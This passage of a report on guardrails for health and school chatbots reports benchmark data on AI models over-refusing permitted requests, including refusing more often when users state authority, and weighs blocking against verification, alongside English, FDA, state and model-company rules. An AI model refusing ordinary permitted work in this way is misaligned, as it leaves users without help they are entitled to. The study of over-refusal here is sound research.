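We can learn little from these rates about how often models refuse ordinary questions. A prompt counted as hard only if at least 10 of the 30 models had refused it, so the average refusal rate had to be at least 33%, and it was 42%. The ranking is more informative because it shows that models differ enormously on the same prompts. But a low refusal rate isn't always good. Meditron also refused few of the toxic prompts, and Qwen-Max refused fewer of them than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models did.

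The researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords, which probably inflated some of the refusal rates. They also had another model judge whether each reply was useful, and they report high rates of useful answers for GPT, Claude and Gemini on the same hard prompts. If GPT-5 had really refused two thirds of those prompts, it could have given useful answers to at most one third, so some useful answers must have contained wording that the search counted as a refusal.

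The "acceptable" label is also debatable for some prompts. One is a request for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the close examination of skin, so this could be a request to make images support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it. The request might be reasonable from a lecturer preparing a class on diagnostic error, but a clinic wouldn't want its chatbot to answer it for a patient. The right label depends on who the user is, which the benchmark doesn't specify.

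Tests on more ordinary requests give lower refusal rates. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that helps patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of them, and 44 models refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, so the problem persisted in recent models. Models that were better at rejecting harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench, an earlier general benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, had found a strong link between the two kinds of refusal. The robot's harmless instructions may have been easier to recognise as harmless than OR-Bench's prompts, which were written to look toxic.

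Professional work may also need an answer between yes and no. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models that review treatment recommendations for a molecular tumour board, a panel of specialists who choose cancer treatments using a tumour's genetics. Some recommendations are only partly supported by the evidence and need a qualified clinician's review. A model can fail by labelling one of these unsupported, or by labelling it supported and leaving out the caveats. The benchmark counts both as "clinical over-refusal", though the second is closer to excessive permission. A hard guardrail would force one of these mistakes, while a soft one could pass the recommendation to the board with a warning. Passing it on with a warning would be a poor choice for a patients' chatbot, whose users can't weigh the evidence.

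### Anyone can claim to be a nurse

Most of these conflicts would be easier to resolve if the user's role were known. But a pupil can type "I'm a teacher and I need the answer key", and once pupils learn that this works, more of them will do it. Many people also have no reason to state their role. A nurse in a hurry just asks for the dose, and a 13-year-old doesn't begin by giving her age.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real requests from an American student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They also refused more often when users stated that they had authority to do the task. The researchers suggest that the models treated the justification as a sign of an attack. This evidence comes from cybersecurity, and models might treat a nurse differently,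 but an operator shouldn't assume that inviting users to state their role will reduce false alarms.

Knowing a user's real role doesn't establish their purpose either. A doctor may have an eating disorder, and a teacher may be taking an evening course and want hints instead of answers. Writing style is a poor substitute for asking the user, because a patient with a long illness may know medical vocabulary as well as a junior doctor.

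### What each remedy costs

An operator can build separate products, verify accounts, treat everyone as vulnerable or simply believe what users say. The best choice depends largely on who uses the service. Suppose a drug information service has 1,000 replies that each score 10%, and the costs are those of the patients' chatbot and the pharmacists' tool. All the pharmacists state their role truthfully, and a fifth of the patients falsely claim to be pharmacists. The table gives the expected cost, again counting one wrong block as 1.

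| Policy | 900 pharmacists, 100 patients | 100 pharmacists, 900 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Block every reply | 900 | 900 |
| Pass every reply | 850 | 4,450 |
| Believe the role that users give | 530 | 1,570 |
| Verify every role | 450, plus the cost of checking | 850, plus the cost of checking |

If most users are pharmacists, believing them provides most of the benefit of verification. If most are patients, believing them lets 180 patients past the check, which is much worse than blocking every reply. Blocking, the cautious default, is then nearly as good as verification and needs no checking. The numbers are invented, but an operator could replace them with its own estimates.

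A cautious guardrail is easy to set up, but it can deprive users of useful answers. Lyu and colleagues' cautious guardrail, for instance, altered or blocked most replies to acceptable health prompts. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources. The table omits this risk, so it makes blocking look better than it is. A less drastic default is to give general information that is safe for everyone. A chatbot could discuss sleep, strength and enjoyable exercise without setting a weight target, although a dietitian would find that answer not detailed enough.

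Verified accounts can use a hospital's staff login or a school's class list, which cost little where they already exist. A public service would have to check licences or identity documents, and would then hold sensitive data. Some people who need help with their mental health might stay away if they had to give their names. Verification also excludes people with a legitimate need but no credential, such as someone who manages a parent's medicines at home. And it doesn't prevent a pupil from using a teacher's unlocked laptop, because it only establishes who owns the account.

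If a setting has its own product, the way people get access identifies the setting. OpenAI already sells a product for clinical work, and OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes further additions to that product. Clinicians can look up patients' records through it, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). A guardrail with access to those records could check a dose against the patient's kidney function even if the clinician didn't mention it.

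A product can also have a very narrow purpose. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes ED ESSI, a rule-based chatbot for older adolescents and adults waiting for eating-disorder treatment. Health professionals and people who had recovered from an eating disorder helped design its single 30-minute session. Its intended users all have the same kind of need, so its makers could write for that need from the start.

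The main drawback of separate products is that each needs its own criteria and tests. At the rates estimated earlier for hand-written checks, splitting one application into two could add about 89 hours of work, though sharing criteria such as "the result is right" would reduce this. The operator also has to notice when the audience changes, as NEDA's audience did after the news reports about its helpline.

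A chatbot can just ask users about their background when a false answer would do little harm. If a beginner says she is a professional programmer, she gets a one-line function she can't read, but she can then ask for a longer one.

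## Who sets the criteria, and can official standards replace checks written for each application?

Official standards can give developers some of the criteria they need, but developers still have to test whether each check works, which is the larger job. England's standards for schools come closest to a list that a developer could encode. American rules on medical software and chatbots deal mainly with who may use a product and who is responsible for it.

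### England's standards for schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for schools and colleges in England. The current version, dated 19 January 2026, is written for companies that make or supply educational software, though schools can also use it to choose products. The standards are guidance, but they overlap with laws that suppliers must follow, such as those on data protection. A supplier that builds on another company's model is responsible for making sure that the model also meets the standards.

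The department expects filtering in products for pupils to work throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite misspellings. The filter should adjust to a pupil's age and needs, and take account of context. It must be effective and reliable, but the department sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. A supplier could therefore argue that MD-Judge 2 and the smaller Granite Guardian both meet the standard, although the second raises far more false alarms.

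Products should also log prompts and replies, explain to pupils why content was blocked, and alert staff to harmful searches or signs that a child is at risk. Teachers should get reports on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them.

The department added standards on cognitive development in the 2026 update. By default, products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should start with hints, ask the pupil for a first step, and hold back the full solution until the pupil has tried.

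Some of the standards can be turned into code almost directly. Code can block a product's activation until the school has entered contact details for its safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. A pattern match can catch "I think", which the department wants products to avoid so that pupils don't mistake them for people, though it would also flag a quotation from Descartes in a philosophy lesson. Most of the standards on learning need more interpretation.

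### From one sentence to a runnable check

The department expects products to "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". In one problem from the Turkish trial, the pupil had to find the line 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. For that problem, a developer might write this check:

```python
def passes(reply, pupil_messages, question, answer, review=False):
    shows_solution = answer in reply.replace(" ", "")
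    has_tried = any("=" in m and m not in question for m in pupil_messages)
    return review or has_tried or not shows_solution
```

Here `answer` is `"2x-3y+13=0"`, and the function returns `True` if the tutor may send the reply. These lines contain or depend on seven decisions that the department leaves to the developer.

| Wording | What the developer has to decide | Choice made here |
|---|---|---|
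| "full solution" | Whether the final answer alone counts, and in which forms | The final equation, in one form only |
| "learner attempt" | Whether a wrong or partial step is enough | Any message with an equals sign |
| "genuine" | How to recognise a guess or copied work | The message must not come from the question |
| "after" | How long an attempt counts for, and how many hints come first | One attempt unlocks the answer, with no hints |
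| Exceptions "such as the review of prior knowledge" | Who can switch the rule off | Whoever sets `review` |
| None | What happens to a reply that fails | Left to the application |
| None | How many mistakes the check may make | Not measured |

The check correctly stops the tutor from giving the equation to a pupil who has written only "just tell me". But that pupil can get the equation by typing "x = 1", while a pupil who correctly writes "the slope is two thirds" can't, because the message has no equals sign. The tutor can also give any pupil the answer as y = 2x/3 + 13/3, which is the same line in a form the check doesn't detect.

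An LLM judge would probably handle all three cases better. Its prompt would still have to define a genuine attempt, and someone would have to label pupils' messages to measure how often the judge was right. Two teachers might disagree about whether "slope = 2" counts, since it is wrong but shows some work. A language model could also extract the rule from the department's document, as Kang and colleagues did with other school policies, or translate it into logic, but neither would define "genuine".

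The department has nevertheless decided when a tutor may give a pupil the answer, which developers would otherwise decide for themselves. GPT Tutor's instructions told it never to give the full solution, while SHAPE's rule lets a pupil who has mastered every prerequisite get the answer immediately. Under the English standards, even that pupil normally has to try the problem first.

### Software for doctors and software for patients

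In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
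2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not a patient or caregiver.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The table applies these conditions to some of the agency's own examples.

| Software | User | Is it a device? |
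|---|---|---|
| Warns that two drugs interact | Professional | No, if the professional can review the basis |
| Lists approved treatments for a patient's asthma | Professional | No, on the same condition |
| Raises an alarm for a possible stroke or sepsis | Professional | Yes, partly because the decision is urgent |
| Calculates an insulin dose from a meal and a blood sugar reading | Patient | Yes |

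Urgency matters because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it. A tool might list the options for a patient whom sertraline hasn't helped, with the guideline behind each. It could qualify for the exemption if only psychiatrists use it, but it is a device if the patient sees the same list as a recommendation.

At a March 2026 town hall on FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software that uses a language model may meet the fourth condition if it gives professionals enough information to review. The agency recommends identifying the sources and pointing out missing data. A developer could check that every recommendation names a dated guideline and that the reply lists any expected test result that is missing, but a reply could pass both checks and still recommend the wrong drug.

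An exemption therefore doesn't mean the FDA has found the software safe. Software classed as a device may also go unreviewed, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, and that commercial chatbots fell outside its remit. One lawyer told the publication that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

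### Illinois and therapy by chatbot

An Illinois law of August 2025, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), forbids any person or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law also bars these professionals from using AI to make therapeutic decisions or to communicate therapeutically with clients, according to Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists*.

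No output check can make a forbidden service legal. But the maker of a general wellness chatbot might want a criterion that its replies do not amount to therapy, and would then have to define therapy. This could be hard, because a therapist and a neighbour might give the same advice, such as the chatbot's suggestion in the earlier example that a walk or a call to a friend might help a recently divorced man.

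Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that five more states have passed restrictions this year, joining Illinois and Nevada. Utah allows such chatbots if they make the proper disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. From January 2027, Oregon will require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and will let people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Lyu and colleagues' crisis check would help a chatbot meet Oregon's rule, but it would not make a therapy chatbot lawful in Illinois.

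### What the model companies require

A developer who uses another company's model also has to follow that company's rules. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy treats diagnosing a condition, interpreting symptoms and recommending or changing a medicine or dose as high-risk. A qualified person who can change such advice has to review it before it reaches the patient, and the patient has to know that AI helped produce it.

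General information and explanations of a diagnosis that a professional has already given are exempt. A clinic using Claude could therefore let its chatbot explain what sertraline does, but a pharmacist or prescriber would have to review advice such as "take 100 mg a day from tomorrow". A guardrail that blocked every reply containing a dose would help the clinic comply, but it wouldn't catch a reply that interpreted a blood test.

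Anthropic's rules for health have also changed within about a year. The 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current requirements also cover decisions made with the model's help, such as who goes first on a hospital waiting list. A hospital that had written its checks for the old policy would need new ones.

In education, the same requirements apply to decisions about admissions, important exams and academic misconduct, but not to ordinary tutoring. Products for under-18s must follow additional guidelines and all applicable laws. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells developers that they are "best positioned to address risks specific to" their deployment.

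OpenAI revised its rules on 20 November 2026, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified protections for children and teenagers and clarified requirements for high-stakes uses. An earlier version, *Usage policies*, barred tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", which is close to Anthropic's current rule. Because OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, some requirement of this kind probably remains.

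OpenAI has also published criteria that developers can use directly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes ready-made policies on six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals
- dangerous challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods

A small company could give these policies to a guard model that takes its policy as input, instead of writing its own. OpenAI calls them a starting point and not a guarantee of safety. None of the six subjects covers homework, so a tutoring application would still need criteria for when to give an answer.

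### How much would sharing save?

At the rates estimated earlier, writing criteria and labelling outputs for a thousand tutoring applications would take about 49 person-years. If a standard supplied all the criteria, ready to run, labelling the outputs would still take about 46.

Shared tests could save far more time. If the thousand applications shared one labelled test set and each developer read only 120 of their own outputs, which would take 10 hours, the total would fall to less than 6 person-years. With 2% of outputs bad, those 120 would include only two or three bad ones. That is too few to measure a check's recall, though the developer could still spot a check that raised many false alarms. Developers would have to rely on the shared set to measure recall, and a guard can do much better on a test set than in use.

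The English standards have no such test set. The Department for Education is working with Oxford researchers to collect examples of the standards in practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*. These examples could help a developer decide what counts as a genuine attempt, but the call is for illustrations of imagined products rather than labelled test cases.

The FDA is considering common benchmarks for medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper compares them to the exams and supervised practice that doctors go through, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency would test the final product as configured for use, not just the underlying model. It also suggests letting model companies file confidential information once, for use in reviews of many devices. Applied Clinical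 Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise any use of the model, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes these ideas as neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy.

### Why local criteria remain

A mistake in a shared criterion affects every product that follows it. If the department is wrong to discourage complete worked examples, for instance, pupils across the country will get worse help. With local criteria, some schools would try the alternative and others could learn from the results. The department says, though, that it may change these standards as evidence comes in.

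Requirements for what a check should do also differ between places. The English standards require products for pupils to detect distress, including from "negative emotional cues". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, describes restrictions on AI in psychotherapy, including a ban on detecting emotions or mental states. A school product might fall outside such a ban, but a supplier selling in both places would need legal advice before switching on the same detector. Anthropic forbids emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons, so a supplier using Claude would have to rely on that exception. Even within England, the Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) warns staff that AI use appropriate in one setting may not be appropriate in another.

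Schools may also mistake a supplier's declaration of compliance for evidence of safety. In *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI*, 2Simple marks its tool as "Aligned" with the standards on cognitive development, but also as "Not applicable" because only teachers use it. The second label is fair, since those standards cover products for pupils. But a head teacher who counted the "Aligned" labels would learn nothing about the tool's effect on learning. Another supplier, Teachmate (2026), published its own account of how it meets each standard, and two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. Their experience may well have made them more practical, but an independent test of the product would give schools better evidence.

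The FDA revised its guidance in January without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size.

Much of the responsibility falls on the company that builds the application, whoever writes the standards. The Department for Education assigns it to suppliers, the FDA to device makers and Anthropic to its customers. Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) that hospitals and doctors' groups want this too, because they think the makers are best able to evaluate their tools. But a maker that rents its model from another company may know little about why the model refuses some requests and not others, a problem that Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also describes. If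 the model company changes that behaviour, the developer may find out only by rerunning the tests.
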